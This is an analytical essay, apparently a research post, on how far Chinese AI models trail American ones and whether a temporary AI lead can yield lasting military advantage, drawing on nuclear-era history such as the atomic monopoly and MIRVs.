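Two sources from December 2026 seem to disagree about how far Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the frontier. On 3 December, the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it only 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. Three days later, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Have American Models Pulled Ahead Again?"), pointed out that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and Kimi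 K3.1 Pro came twelfth with 47.

Both estimates may be right, because one measures the gap in time and the other in points. If American models improved quickly during the autumn, a model could be three months behind and still trail by 18 points. The ranking also depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding realistic software projects, scientific research tasks and more private questions. Under the old version, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world.

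Percentages can mislead in the same way, because they don't show how long China would need to close the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". On the revised Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28 percent below the leader.

### Why the figures differ

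DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between public and private tests. Developers can practice on public questions, and some of the answers may end up in a model's training data. On one well-known set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

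*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 sets of tests. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty settings can lower the scores. Some makers of closed models also had access to supposedly private questions. Even so, public tests alone probably understate the lag.

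The measured lead also depends on the length of the task. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. In the simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. If it holds up, the follower is at a greater disadvantage in real military operations, which are rarely short.

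Published lags also leave out models that developers have not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although it may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, but the public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, only in June. Dating that capability by its public release would miss about three and a half months of the American lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety tests before release, perhaps a month longer.

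A follower's model can be much cheaper to use. At list prices, a long attack on a simulated network cost AISI's testers about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help when they are independent and one success is enough, but they help much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step or the first failed attempt alerts the defenders.

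### What could lengthen the lag

Computing power is probably the biggest influence on how long a lead lasts. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips for years, but Chinese companies have partly got around them by renting American chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center.

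A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by requiring licenses to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

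A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as competitive as before. If, hypothetically, every new Moonshot model were four months behind at release, it would fall another month behind each month until the next one. With six months between releases, the lag would rise from four months to ten and average seven. With twelve months, it would rise to sixteen and average ten. Other Chinese companies could release models in the meantime, but their average lag would also grow if they released less often.

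One of them, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), is already behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. A source told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new rule could push the release to 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure on the whole industry from both the American government and American AI companies.

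These reports rely largely on anonymous sources and predictions, and the rule is only a few weeks old. Z.AI has responded by making smaller models more efficient, and says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. More importantly, earlier export controls were in force during much of the period in which Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. Those controls may have kept the lag from shrinking further, but they did not extend it to years. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders are calling for technological self-reliance. If Chinese factories learn to make enough good chips, the controls will lose much of their effect.

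A longer lag would not necessarily strengthen the case for racing. Export controls slow the follower without requiring the leader to go faster, so a critic of racing can support them. They may also make it safer for the leader to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish China's homegrown AI capabilities from those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. The more China's progress depends on American models and chips, the less it could catch up during an American slowdown, provided the United States could cut off its access to them.

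### From models to military systems

All these figures describe models, while a battle depends on the systems that forces actually have in the field. Public data on those are thin. No public test compares American and Chinese software for managing a battle, and both countries keep much of their work secret. A simple sum shows why the lag in models is a poor substitute:

lag in fielded systems = lag in models + (rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time)

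"Fielding time" means the time a military needs to turn an available model into a working system with trained users. If the lag in models is seven months, and American forces need 18 months to field a system while the PLA needs 12, the American lead in the field is only one month. If the PLA needs 18 months and the Americans 12, the lead is 13 months. These numbers are invented, because nobody outside the two governments seems to know the real ones. Hegseth's 30-day rule and the PLA's short deadlines for prototypes don't establish them.

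The calculation also assumes that the system needs a frontier model, but many systems do not. A drone or missile has room for only a small computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, either side could equip small systems with models about as good as the previous year's best, and having the best model in a data center would matter less for those systems.

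Cyber operations are probably where the two lags are most alike, since the weapon is software. But scaling01 points out that in a war, chips would limit how many copies of a model each side could run and how fast. The PLA could therefore match the best American model and still be able to attack or defend far fewer networks at once.

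## What a temporary lead is worth

If American AI models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and American forces field them quickly enough, the United States will repeatedly have a few months in which it can do things China cannot yet match. According to premise 2, it will seldom turn those months into a lasting gain. It could try by winning a war, by influencing China without a war, or by using the lead to get something it can keep.

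### How a lead can pay

To win a war with a temporary lead, a state must have enough of the new weapon to affect the outcome, then start and decide the war before its rival catches up. If the lead lasts seven months from the day the first units are ready, and factories need five months to equip the rest of the army, the state has two months left for the war. A state that only wants to defend itself leaves the starting date to its rival, which has good reason to wait if it expects to catch up soon.

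A lead can also change a rival's behavior without a war. *Deterrence* means discouraging a rival from acting, and *compellence* means making it do something or stop doing something. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that supporters of nuclear superiority confuse the two. In their view, a state needs a nuclear force that can survive any attack and do unacceptable damage in return, and weapons beyond that add no security. They argue mainly against the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, whose school holds that the state with the better arsenal can threaten more credibly to escalate a crisis, so its opponent is more likely to back down.

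Both sides cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, quotes President Richard Nixon's later view that it had been "no contest", because the United States had ten times the Soviet strength. Preble and Ruiz regard the outcome as a compromise. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense history, the United States had superior nuclear forces and superior conventional forces near Cuba, so the crisis cannot show what the nuclear lead achieved alone. If the nuclear lead did win the crisis, it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to catch up. The Soviets then began a concerted missile buildup and reached rough parity by 1972.

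A secret weapon also can't scare a rival, but once the leader shows that it works, the rival knows what to copy, as OpenAI's competitors did after they saw o1.

Some gains outlast the lead that produced them. A leader might take territory, sign a favorable treaty, form an alliance or destroy the rival's weapons program. Some people expect self-improving AI to turn a short lead into a permanent one. In each case, the leader must be able to keep what it has won after the rival catches up. A rival that accepts a settlement only because it is temporarily weaker will probably challenge it when that weakness ends.

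### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two programs cost the same. One produces a new weapon and a lead of *L* months, each worth *a* = 10 units of security. The other repairs weaknesses that a rival could exploit with the same weapon. The repairs save nothing until the rival has the weapon, then save *m* = 2 units a month until they become obsolete in month *T* = 60.

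value of the lead = *aL* = 10*L*

value of mitigation = *m*(*T* − *L*) = 2(60 − *L*)

| Length of lead | Value of the lead | Value of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70 | 106 |
| 10 months | 100 | 100 |
| 14 months | 140 | 92 |

The programs are equally valuable when *L* = *mT*/(*a* + *m*), which is 120/12, or 10 months. A month of the lead is worth five times as much as a month of mitigation, but with a seven-month lead the repairs are useful for 53 months and are worth more in total. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, seven months, is below the 10-month threshold, while its longest, fourteen months, is above it.

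The result also depends heavily on the other numbers. With a seven-month lead, repairs that save only 1 unit a month are worth 53, which is less than the lead is worth. If attackers instead find a way around the repairs in month 42, the two programs are worth 70 each.

Suppose there is a chance *p* that the lead brings a lasting gain worth 1,000 units. A seven-month lead is then worth 70 + 1,000*p*, which is more than 106 if *p* is above 3.6 percent. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a few percentage points, so two careful planners could do the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions. A small chance of disaster can also change the result. Leaving out any lasting gain, if racing brings a chance *q* of losing 1,000 units, perhaps through an accident or a war that a frightened rival starts, even a 14-month lead is worth less than mitigation once *q* is above 4.8 percent.

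The sum spreads the value of the lead evenly over time, which is wrong if a state expects a war soon. Suppose a month of the lead is worth 2 units in peace and 100 in war. Seven months of peace are worth 14, but if one of those months is spent at war, the total is 112, which is more than mitigation is worth. If the war comes in month 20, the lead has expired and the repairs may be worth far more than 2 units a month. The Pentagon's 2027 date for Taiwan is therefore a reason to value a lead in that year much more than one in 2030.

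Even if a new lead begins whenever an old one ends, as defenders of racing expect, the leader has to pay for each new program, and the rival still gets each weapon seven months later and can do harm with it. So the choice between the two programs stays much the same each time, unless the newer weapon also protects against the older one or the state runs out of useful repairs. The calculation also leaves out attackers other than the rival, such as criminals, whom the repairs might stop from the first day, and the possibility that the leader's effort makes the rival hurry.

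### The nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a much greater lead in nuclear weapons than anyone now has in AI. No other country had the atomic bomb for a little over 49 months, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

Most American officials expected the monopoly to last longer. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, estimated in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years to build a bomb. Two months later, Groves told the Senate it would take 15 to 20. President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the achievement, according to War on the Rocks. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came closer, predicting in 1946 that another country would need about five years.

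Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse predictions about when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. Groves, for example, knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The resulting shortage slowed the Soviet program, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it. Groves also judged the ruined Soviet economy by normal standards, but Stalin was willing to force the whole economy to serve the project.

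*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a similar mistake by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In 1946, its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. They had good evidence against it. A factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviets did not have the ore.

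These errors matter for anyone who hopes to exploit a lead before it ends. An American plan to act in 1952, a year before the expected Soviet bomb, would have come almost three years too late.

The monopoly was also hard to use. According to the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the American stockpile grew from two bombs in 1945 to 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took command of the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and not one crew hit its target. For most of the 49 months, then, the United States could not have dropped many atomic bombs accurately.

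Even a successful attack might not have won a war. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, cites a May 1949 military study that concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American planners expected that the Soviet army would meanwhile overrun continental Europe, in about six months or as little as two. The Western allies would then have had to fight their way back, much as they had in 1944.

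### What the monopoly obtained

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from challenging the United States. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany, but American, British and French troops held the western part of the city. In June 1948, as the Western powers prepared to create a West German state, the Soviet Union cut the city's road, rail and river links to the west. The timing is odd, because Stalin could have waited for his own bomb, which was on the way. He seems to have thought it too dangerous to let a West German state form in the meantime.

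Stalin was careful in Berlin, though. Soviet forces first tested Western reactions with months of minor harassment. They left the air routes open, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the supply flights into the city. They also let the western sectors go on trading with the Soviet zone and made few preparations for a wider war. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, having failed to prevent the creation of a new West German state. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to fear of the bomb, which fits what Soviet leaders said in private at other times. But there is little direct evidence that they discussed an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. Stalin may have wanted to avoid another world war even if the United States had not had the bomb.

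Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness. American officials had hoped the bomb would make him more flexible at the conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, but he became more stubborn. The bomb also led him to order a crash program to build a Soviet one, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

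The monopoly's most lasting benefit may have been its effect on the Americans themselves. Holloway argues that the bomb gave them the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The alliance has outlived the monopoly by more than 75 years. This is good evidence against a strict version of premise 2, since a temporary lead helped produce something lasting. It is harder to tell how much the lead helped, because the treaty also rested on American wealth and European fear of the Soviet army. The United States also stayed well ahead after 1949. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of that year.

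Soviet policy also did not change at once when the American monopoly ended. Stalin did agree in January 1950 to support a North Korean attack on South Korea, which he had opposed four months earlier, but Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China influenced that decision more than the Soviet atomic test did. A few months later, *NSC 68*, a major strategy paper from the US National Security Council, said that America's atomic force could deliver "a powerful blow" but was "not sufficient by itself" to improve the country's position in the Cold War.

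### Why the United States did not stop the Soviet bomb

The United States could, in theory, have made its nuclear monopoly permanent by attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. This would have been a *preventive war*, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who saw a case for it. According to Botting's *From the Ruins of the Reich* (1985), Winston Churchill proposed in 1948 that the West order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany while only America had the bomb, and destroy their cities if they refused. Gentile describes the idea as widespread among American military planners, though they often expressed it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

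That dislike was probably the main reason the idea was never seriously considered, according to the Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon. Another reason was the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, so the West could contain him without a war.

An attack also faced practical obstacles. In 1948, the United States had 50 bombs and poor information about targets, and the Soviet Union would have responded by invading Western Europe. Bombing laboratories and reactors would not have destroyed Soviet scientists' knowledge, so the United States would have needed to occupy the country or inspect it indefinitely to keep them from starting again. The belief that the Soviet bomb was years away presumably also made an attack seem less urgent.

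Stalin took the danger seriously. After the Soviet test, he remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union. A monopoly might therefore still be useful to a state willing to start a war, but the case shows that a state with an overwhelming technical lead can find the only way to make it permanent too damaging, too uncertain and, to its own people, wrong.

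### Missiles with several warheads

The next American leads were shorter. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so three years later. In August 1968, the United States first tested multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to drop several nuclear warheads on separate targets. It had them ready to deploy by 1970.

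The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. MIRVs were attractive because they let the United States multiply its warheads cheaply, without building new silos, and overwhelm Soviet anti-missile defenses. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, later called them the only feasible response, as Michael Krepon recounts in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

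Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, misjudged how soon the Soviets would follow. In 1969, the American arms control agency predicted that the Soviet Union could have large missiles with eight warheads by 1978, but the Soviets began deploying them in 1974. In June 1972, Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year arms agreement Nixon had just signed, even if the Soviets built MIRVs. He was right about total warheads, but the Soviets overtook the United States in warheads on land-based missiles, where the fear of a surprise attack was greatest.

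The agreement made this worse. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, which seemed fair while only the Americans had MIRVs. Once the Soviets had MIRVs too, the United States lost its advantage and was left with fewer missiles. It had accepted a lasting disadvantage in return for a temporary lead. In Nixon's defense, the Americans weren't building more missiles anyway, and without the agreement the Soviet number might have kept growing.

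MIRVs also give an advantage to whoever shoots first. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. That takes two missiles if each carries one warhead, but a single missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos. In the late 1970s, American analysts often assumed that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles with 210 of their own 1,400. Soviet missiles were also larger and could carry heavier warheads, so MIRVs suited the Soviets especially well, even though the Americans had developed them first.

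Some Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" from the early 1980s until new American missiles were ready, when the Soviet Union could use a temporary lead to attack or, more likely, to intimidate. This fear helped to justify two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to shoot down missiles.

### Podvig's reply

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) argues that the window never existed. It uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defense official, to compare American estimates with Soviet records. American intelligence believed that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets, while Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 meters.

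The difference sounds small, but silos are so strong that a warhead must explode very close to one to destroy it. A standard formula gives the chance that a warhead lands close enough:

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²)

Here *C* is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land, and *R* is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. Suppose *R* is 300 meters. Two warheads then destroy a silo 86 percent of the time if *C* is 250 meters, but only 54 percent of the time if *C* is 400 meters. With two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos, the larger *C* raises the number of surviving silos from about 140 to about 460.

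Podvig calculated from the actual warheads and missiles that the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the ability American intelligence thought it had a decade earlier. The Americans had also assumed that Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, when the strongest could withstand 1,500 and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. Even a perfect strike on American silos would have left the submarines and bombers, which could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value.

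In 1972, the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a successful Soviet strike on the silos "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force thought the danger grossly exaggerated. Podvig also argues that the Soviets were mainly trying to make sure they could retaliate. They spent heavily on mobile missiles and early warning, and did not deploy a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. His evidence on intentions is less conclusive than his figures on accuracy, because a state can improve its ability to retaliate and still welcome the chance to strike first.

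If Podvig is right, Soviet MIRVs damaged American security less than many people believed, although fear of them still led both sides to spend money and distrust each other. Kissinger came to regret the decision before that fear peaked, telling reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon doubts that Kissinger had overlooked those implications. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), he points to a July 1970 memo in which Kissinger warned Nixon that the silos would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too.

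The United States might have done better to use its lead to negotiate a ban on MIRVs. Satellites and radar could detect MIRV tests, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could count the warheads inside its missiles without inspecting them. A ban was therefore easiest to enforce before the Soviets began testing, which was when the Americans least wanted one. The Soviet ambassador recalled Kissinger joking that it was "very smart" to propose banning something that only the other side had. A ban might have failed anyway, since the Soviets had started developing their own MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, said the refusal to seek a ban harmed American security, but he doubted that Nixon could have persuaded both the Pentagon and Moscow to agree to one.

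## Whether an AI lead could become permanent, and the dangers of trying

The United States could have made its nuclear monopoly permanent only by going to war. Some defenders of racing think AI is different, because an AI system can help build its successor. A country that is slightly ahead at the right moment might then keep pulling away until it has a decisive strategic advantage. If so, premise 2 is wrong about the lead that matters most.

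### The case for a lasting lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, to act as a billion automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "a lead of mere months" might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

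He also fears that a dictatorship with such power might never end, because a ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient robots would no longer need to worry about coups or uprisings. He argues that a comfortable lead makes AI safer, because the leader has time to stop and fix problems. A leader two years ahead could pause for six months, but would not risk doing so with a lead of only two months.

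Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the point more cautiously in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that if China could get millions of advanced chips, both countries would have very powerful AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies would be alone at the frontier for a while. Amodei raised the possibility that, because AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and used it to argue for export controls.

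Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI does most of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up.
2. The leader has the best AI researchers, so the gap widens.
3. The leader uses its better AI to build far better weapons.
4. Those weapons allow it to disarm even a nuclear power at little cost to itself.

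The leader could then forbid anyone else to build advanced AI. Aschenbrenner would prefer to do this by offering China a deal. Once China saw that it was going to lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on dangerous technology.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

A follower can stay seven months behind and still fall further behind in ability. If an ability doubles at regular intervals, then

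leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 7-month lag | Ratio with a 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 11 | 128 |

The middle row is close to a real measurement. Amadori and colleagues cite research by METR, which tests AI models, showing that the length of tasks AI systems could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead can give its AI tasks twice as long as its rival can. If AI research sped up until task length doubled every two months, the same lead would mean tasks eleven times as long.

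An elevenfold advantage in training does not make a country eleven times as powerful. In Amodei's made-up illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. On those figures, an elevenfold advantage adds about 20 percentage points. That can still matter a great deal, since Amodei thinks a tenfold increase may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

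The formula also shows that faster progress alone cannot make a lead permanent. Suppose abilities double every two months for a few years, then run into some limit and double only once a year. The leader's advantage peaks at eleven to one. Seven months after the leader slows down, the follower reaches the same point, and the ratio is back to 1.5 to one. To make its lead permanent, the leader must therefore either lengthen the lag or stop the follower during the months when its advantage is largest. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the second option, in which a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it builds up its economy and armed forces.

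### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI already does some of the work of AI research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably visible, because AI coding agents have become so important in AI engineering. The agents' importance doesn't show, however, that AI progress as a whole has sped up.

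Many researchers expect a much larger effect later. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. There are reasons to doubt this forecast.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers may also spend time deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. If coding takes up 40 percent of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about one and a half times as fast.

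Even if AI did all the work, progress might not keep accelerating, because discoveries tend to get harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop the next, and each generation does research twice as fast as the last. If each new generation takes one and a half times as much research to develop as the one before, development time falls from 12 months to nine and then to less than seven. If each takes three times as much, development time rises to 18 months and then 27. Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth.

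In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that diminishing returns also help the follower. If each advance costs more than the last, the leader pays the full price, while the follower can save money by distilling the leader's models. They accept that improvements in algorithms might avoid diminishing returns for a time, since each new AI could find more efficient ways to train the next.

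Hardware is another limit. A million automated researchers would need computers for their experiments, and new chips come from factories that take years to build. Amadori and colleagues note that AI might also speed up chip design and production, but this would probably take longer than improving software. A chip shortage would slow the American advance, but it might also preserve the American lead, since China has fewer chips. In that case, the lead would depend more on export controls than on who reached self-improving AI first.

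### From better AI to better weapons

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one particular AI system would win the race, though advocates of racing often speak as if one would. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. An army with level 30 AI might overwhelm one with level 15, but it wouldn't necessarily beat one with level 29. If each level is only a little better than the last, the leader needs to be many levels ahead, and a lead of several months may not be enough. This objection is weaker when progress is fast, because the follower could then fall many levels behind within seven months.

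The follower could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-equipped state. They write that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 and cannot get to level 4 or 5 within a few months. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner also warned that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher. His case for a lasting lead therefore depends on security that he said the laboratories lacked at the time.

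A leader that kept its AI secret would still have to build the weapons, argues the political scientist James Fearon in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would have to build factories, settle thousands of details and retrain the forces. Some of these decisions pit organizations' interests against each other, and intelligence alone does not settle such disputes.

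Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could do more for military industry. But in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could disarm a nuclear rival. A rival seven months behind would have AI as good as the leader started with for at least the last 17 months of that time. It would only need to keep enough of its own nuclear forces safe, not match every weapon.

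Pimpale's forecast in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also depends on AI making weapons much cheaper. He suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware to about a tenth. He supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and most of this is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching their products.

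On these figures, costs would fall only to between a half and a third, not to a tenth, even if AI did all the research and office work for free. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut their production and launch costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some savings there, because many components are expensive mainly due to testing and design work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military products, which carry extra paperwork and security costs. Still, a tenfold reduction without better robots seems optimistic.

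### Whether nuclear deterrence would fail

A nuclear power deters attack as long as it has a *second-strike capability*, meaning that some of its weapons would survive an attack and reach the attacker. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to end this protection through sensors that can find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

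According to Pimpale, an attacker would need to destroy the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost at once, before they could fire, and shoot down any missiles that survived. He thinks these tasks have been too expensive rather than impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers might find one within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

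Much depends on the relative cost of attack and defense. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up with a rival that builds more missiles. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the defender gains the advantage.

Fearon thinks the attack would still be too risky, because so many things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose a country has 200 separate nuclear launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance for each launcher, the probability rises to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one launcher survives. Missile defenses might stop missiles from a surviving launcher, but nobody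 could fully test the defenses either.

The threatened country could also make the task harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and moving its launchers at random. It could also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory in advance. He points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its small nuclear arsenal makes it quite safe from invasion.

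The disagreement is partly about time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state without comparable AI only temporarily, because it will not be able to improve its forces fast enough. That is plausible if the gap stays large for many years. It is much less plausible if China is seven months behind, has its own AI and can see American satellites and interceptors being deployed. Fearon does expect AI to help in smaller conflicts, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. A state that used AI first might seize disputed territory, but this first-mover advantage would fall far short of a decisive strategic one.

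The case for a permanent lead needs all four steps. If each has a 50 percent chance, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that all four hold is about 6 percent. At 40 percent each, it is below 3 percent. The break-even chance in the earlier worked example, 3.6 percent, lies between these two figures. So a planner can doubt every step and still find a permanent lead valuable enough to justify racing, unless the attempt carries comparable dangers.

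### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it does. They wrote shortly after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had advised Congress to fund a race to advanced AI modeled on the Manhattan Project. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this, two beliefs that motivate the race. They then ask what else would follow from these beliefs.

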